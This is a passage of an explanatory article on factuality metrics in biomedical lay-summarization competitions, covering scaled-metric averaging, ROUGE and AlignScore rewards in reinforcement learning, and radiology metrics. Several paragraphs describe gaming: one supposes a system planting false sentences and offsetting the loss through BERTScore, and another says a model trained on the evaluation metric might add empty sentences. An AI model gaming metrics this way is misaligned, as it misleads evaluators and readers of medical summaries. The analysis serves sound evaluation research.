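| 5 | MetinOZU | 0.330 | 0.857 | 16.45 | 0.881 | 0.920 |
| 14 | SXZ | 0.165 | 0.801 | 12.59 | 0.862 | 0.528 |
| 16 | x2z | 0.182 | 0.804 | 12.60 | 0.368 | 0.468 |

SXZ has the second-highest AlignScore of the 16 but is well into the bottom half on SummaC. Across all the entries, AlignScore runs from 0.368 to 0.881 and SummaC from 0.468 to 0.920, so SXZ's scaled scores are:

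- AlignScore: (0.862 - 0.368) / (0.881 - 0.368) = 0.96
- SummaC: (0.528 - 0.468) / (0.920 - 0.468) = 0.13

The two scores average 0.55, a middling result for factuality, although the summaries are nearly the best on one metric and nearly the worst on the other.

The metrics may disagree because they compare each summary sentence with different amounts of source text. SummaC's comparison with single source sentences may be too strict for summaries that condense whole paragraphs, or AlignScore's comparison with longer passages may be too lenient. The organisers report no human check for errors, so the results can't show which metric is right.

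MetinOZU came first on both metrics, but its text was at university level. Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız (2025), in *MetninOzU at BioLaySumm2025*, trained a small language model to write summaries from only the first ten sentences of each article. They also used a second model to simplify the output of a closely related version. After this simplification, AlignScore fell from 0.875 to 0.784 and SummaC from 0.920 to 0.686. The simplification was meant to lower the grade level, which instead rose slightly, from 16.4 to 16.8, while two other readability measures improved. Nobody checked the simplified summaries by hand, so the lower scores could reflect new errors or just new wording.

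### What the average lets a system trade

The scaled scores in the table show how the criteria offset one another. They were calculated by applying the organisers' rules to the 16 listed entries, and they reproduce the published order except that the entries in 11th and 12th place swap.

| Entry | Relevance | Readability | Factuality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUWMIT | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
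| MetinOZU | 0.78 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| SXZ | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| x2z | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

SUWMIT scores 0.39 lower than MetinOZU on factuality but higher overall. Its 0.19 lead on relevance offsets about half of that gap, and its lead on readability is larger than the remainder. At the bottom of the ranking, x2z has the lowest AlignScore and SummaC scores of any entry but finishes almost level with SXZ because its text is easier to read.

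BERTScore has a large influence on the overall score because scaling stretches its narrow range across the entries, 0.801 to 0.870, to run from 0 to 1. If ROUGE counts as a single metric, a BERTScore gain of 0.01 adds 0.012 to the overall score, and AlignScore would have to fall by 0.037 to cancel it.

As a rough illustration, suppose one false sentence in a ten-sentence summary lowers both its AlignScore and its SummaC score by 0.09. A system could then put a false sentence into about one summary in five and recover the whole loss with a 0.01 gain in BERTScore. Ha and colleagues found that BERTScore barely fell when they reversed the evidence behind medical conclusions, so the false sentences might barely lower it.

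The 2025 competition also had a track that required teams to add outside knowledge, such as definitions of medical terms. The organisers used AlignScore and SummaC there too, although a true definition that is missing from the article can't count as supported under either metric. Four teams entered both tracks. Three of them had lower AlignScores in the outside-knowledge track, and three had lower SummaC scores. The teams also changed other parts of their systems, so the definitions may not have caused the lower scores.

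### When a ROUGE reward improved accuracy

Some researchers use a metric as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce more of the outputs that the metric scores highly. Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019) did this for summaries of chest X-ray reports in *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*. In their opening example, the radiologist's summary reported a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). A summary that denied it had a ROUGE-L of 0.77, while a correct summary in different words had 0.44.

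They first trained a model in the standard way, to predict the radiologists' summaries word by word. They then continued training with one or both of two rewards. The first was ROUGE-L. The second used a program called CheXpert to check the generated summary and the radiologist's for a fixed list of findings, such as pneumonia, and was the share of findings on which the two agreed. With nine findings and one disagreement, this reward would be 8/9, or 0.89.

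The table gives scores out of 100 on reports from two hospitals. Factual F1 measures how well the findings in the generated summaries match those in the radiologists' summaries.

| Training | Stanford: ROUGE-L | Stanford: factual F1 | Rhode Island: ROUGE-L | Rhode Island: factual F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.6 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 69.3 |
| With ROUGE-L reward | 49.5 | 63.2 | 55.7 | 73.3 |
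| With correctness reward | 48.0 | 65.9 | 52.9 | 75.4 |
| With both | 49.3 | 64.5 | 54.7 | 74.8 |

The correctness reward raised factual F1 the most, but ROUGE-L alone achieved about 70% of that gain at Stanford and two thirds of it in Rhode Island. This is some of the best evidence in ROUGE's favour, because training on ROUGE-L made the summaries more accurate even though the metric can score a false summary higher than a true one.

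The weakness of the original model probably explains much of this. It wrote "no significant interval change" in 34% of its summaries, compared with 17% for radiologists. That sentence omits the findings and shares few words with a detailed reference, so either reward discourages it. Training with both rewards reduced the sentence's use to 24%. Current models rarely repeat one stock sentence this much, so training with ROUGE has less to correct.

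Two radiologists compared the model trained on both rewards with the original on 50 reports. They judged its summary more correct in 31% of comparisons, less correct in 14% and equal in the rest. They did not rate the model trained on ROUGE alone, so the evidence for its gain comes from CheXpert's labels of the summaries. The researchers also tried newer similarity metrics such as BERTScore, but found they worked poorly on radiology text.

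The correctness reward relies on a reference, so it would also teach a model to repeat any mistake the radiologist made. It needs a short list of possible findings too, which exists for chest X-rays but not for medical research in general.

### A reward that includes AlignScore

AlignScore needs no list of findings, so it can serve as a reward for lay summaries. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Team XSZ at BioLaySumm2025*, the team behind the SXZ entry, combined it with seven other metrics:

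- reward = AlignScore + SummaC + ROUGE-L + BERTScore + LENS - α × (the three reading-difficulty formulas)

They scaled each metric from 0 to 1, and α sets the weight of reading difficulty. For each article, the model wrote four candidate summaries and learned from their rewards. As in the competition's ranking, a closer match to the reference can offset a lower AlignScore.

Xiao and colleagues note that the team did not submit its reinforcement-learning results to the competition. Its entry, which had an AlignScore of 0.862, came from an earlier system that summarised five sections of each article separately and then merged the results.

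In their own tests, Xu and colleagues report that the training raised AlignScore from 0.862 to 0.891 and SummaC from 0.528 to 0.613, and lowered the grade level from 12.6 to 11.8. These gains are hard to trust. The starting figures seem to combine two models, because the factuality scores match the SXZ entry and the readability scores match x2z, which had the lowest AlignScore in the competition. The paper also labels the results as validation scores, yet the baseline's figures are almost identical to those given for the test set. The paper's first version gave the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, but the corrected version omits them.

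Even a clean result would be weak evidence of accuracy, because the model was trained to raise the same metrics used to evaluate it. A model trained on AlignScore might learn to add empty sentences like those that raised scores in Ramprasad and Wallace's tests. To detect this, researchers would need a metric that was not part of the reward, or people to read the summaries.

*Group Relative Policy Optimization for Spanish Clinical Case Report Summarization* (Grazhdanski, 2025) used one of the same training methods on 500 Spanish case reports. Its main results are a ROUGE-L of 0.29 and a BERTScore of 0.76, neither of which measures how often the summaries were wrong.

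### CheXbert and RadGraph

For a new track on lay versions of radiology reports, the 2025 organisers replaced AlignScore and SummaC with two specialised metrics, CheXbert and RadGraph. CheXbert, like CheXpert, identifies the findings in a report. It does this with a language model, and the score is the F1 between the findings in the generated text and those in the reference. RadGraph extracts findings and the relations between them, such as an abnormality and its location, so it can detect differences that a list of findings misses.

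These are the results for the track that used all four collections of reports:

| Rank | Entry | CheXbert | RadGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AEHRC | 0.777 | 0.377 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 baseline | 0.779 | 0.291 |
| 3 | 5cNLP | 0.750 | 0.317 |
| 4 | Llama 3 baseline | 0.806 | 0.286 |
| 5 | CUTN_Bio | 0.704 | 0.216 |

The Llama 3 baseline ranks first on CheXbert and fourth on RadGraph. Kendall's tau between the two metrics is 0, so their rankings of these five entries are uncorrelated.

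Both metrics also depend on the quality of the reference, and here software had written the lay references from the original reports. If the software left out a finding, a system that included it would score lower. Everyday language may also cause scoring errors. Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that CheXpert was less accurate on the main text of reports than on the radiologists' summaries, because the style differed. A lay version that says "collapsed lung" is even further from the language such tools were designed to read.

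### Lay-summary papers in 2026

BioLaySumm does not seem to have run in 2026. *Improving Health Literacy through Lay Summarization of Radiological Reports* (Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız, 2026) lists only the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions. The BioNLP workshop did host other competitions that year, including one on finding medical decisions in hospital discharge summaries (ACL, *Call for Participation*).

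Researchers still average many scaled metrics, as the competition did. The radiology study measures factuality with SummaC, CheXbert and FENICE, which breaks a summary into individual claims and checks each against the source. Their scores often conflict. When the researchers gave one model a list of the medical terms in each report, SummaC fell from 0.68 to 0.31, FENICE rose from 0.42 to 0.55, and CheXbert stayed at 0.89. Reporting only one of these metrics could suggest that the list made the summaries less faithful, more faithful or no different.

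In *Abstracts or full text?*, Evgin and colleagues measure factuality with SummaC, FENICE and LongDocFACTScore, but not AlignScore. They average 11 metrics with equal weight, so these three make up 27% of the overall score. Of their four trained models for eLife, one had the best SummaC score and the best FENICE score (0.96), but also the lowest LongDocFACTScore and the hardest text to read. It came third overall.

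The same study shows how much an average of scaled scores can depend on the other systems in the comparison. Two small models, Qwen and MobileLLM, each summarised the eLife abstracts after seeing three examples. In a table with four trained models, MobileLLM scored 0.66 overall and Qwen 0.64. In a table with ten other prompted versions, MobileLLM still scored 0.66 but Qwen scored 0.74, although the summaries and their underlying scores were the same.

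Evgin and colleagues manually checked only summaries with the lowest factuality scores. They found unsupported or contradictory claims, which suggests that a low score can be a useful warning. To find errors that the metrics missed, they would also have had to read summaries with high scores.
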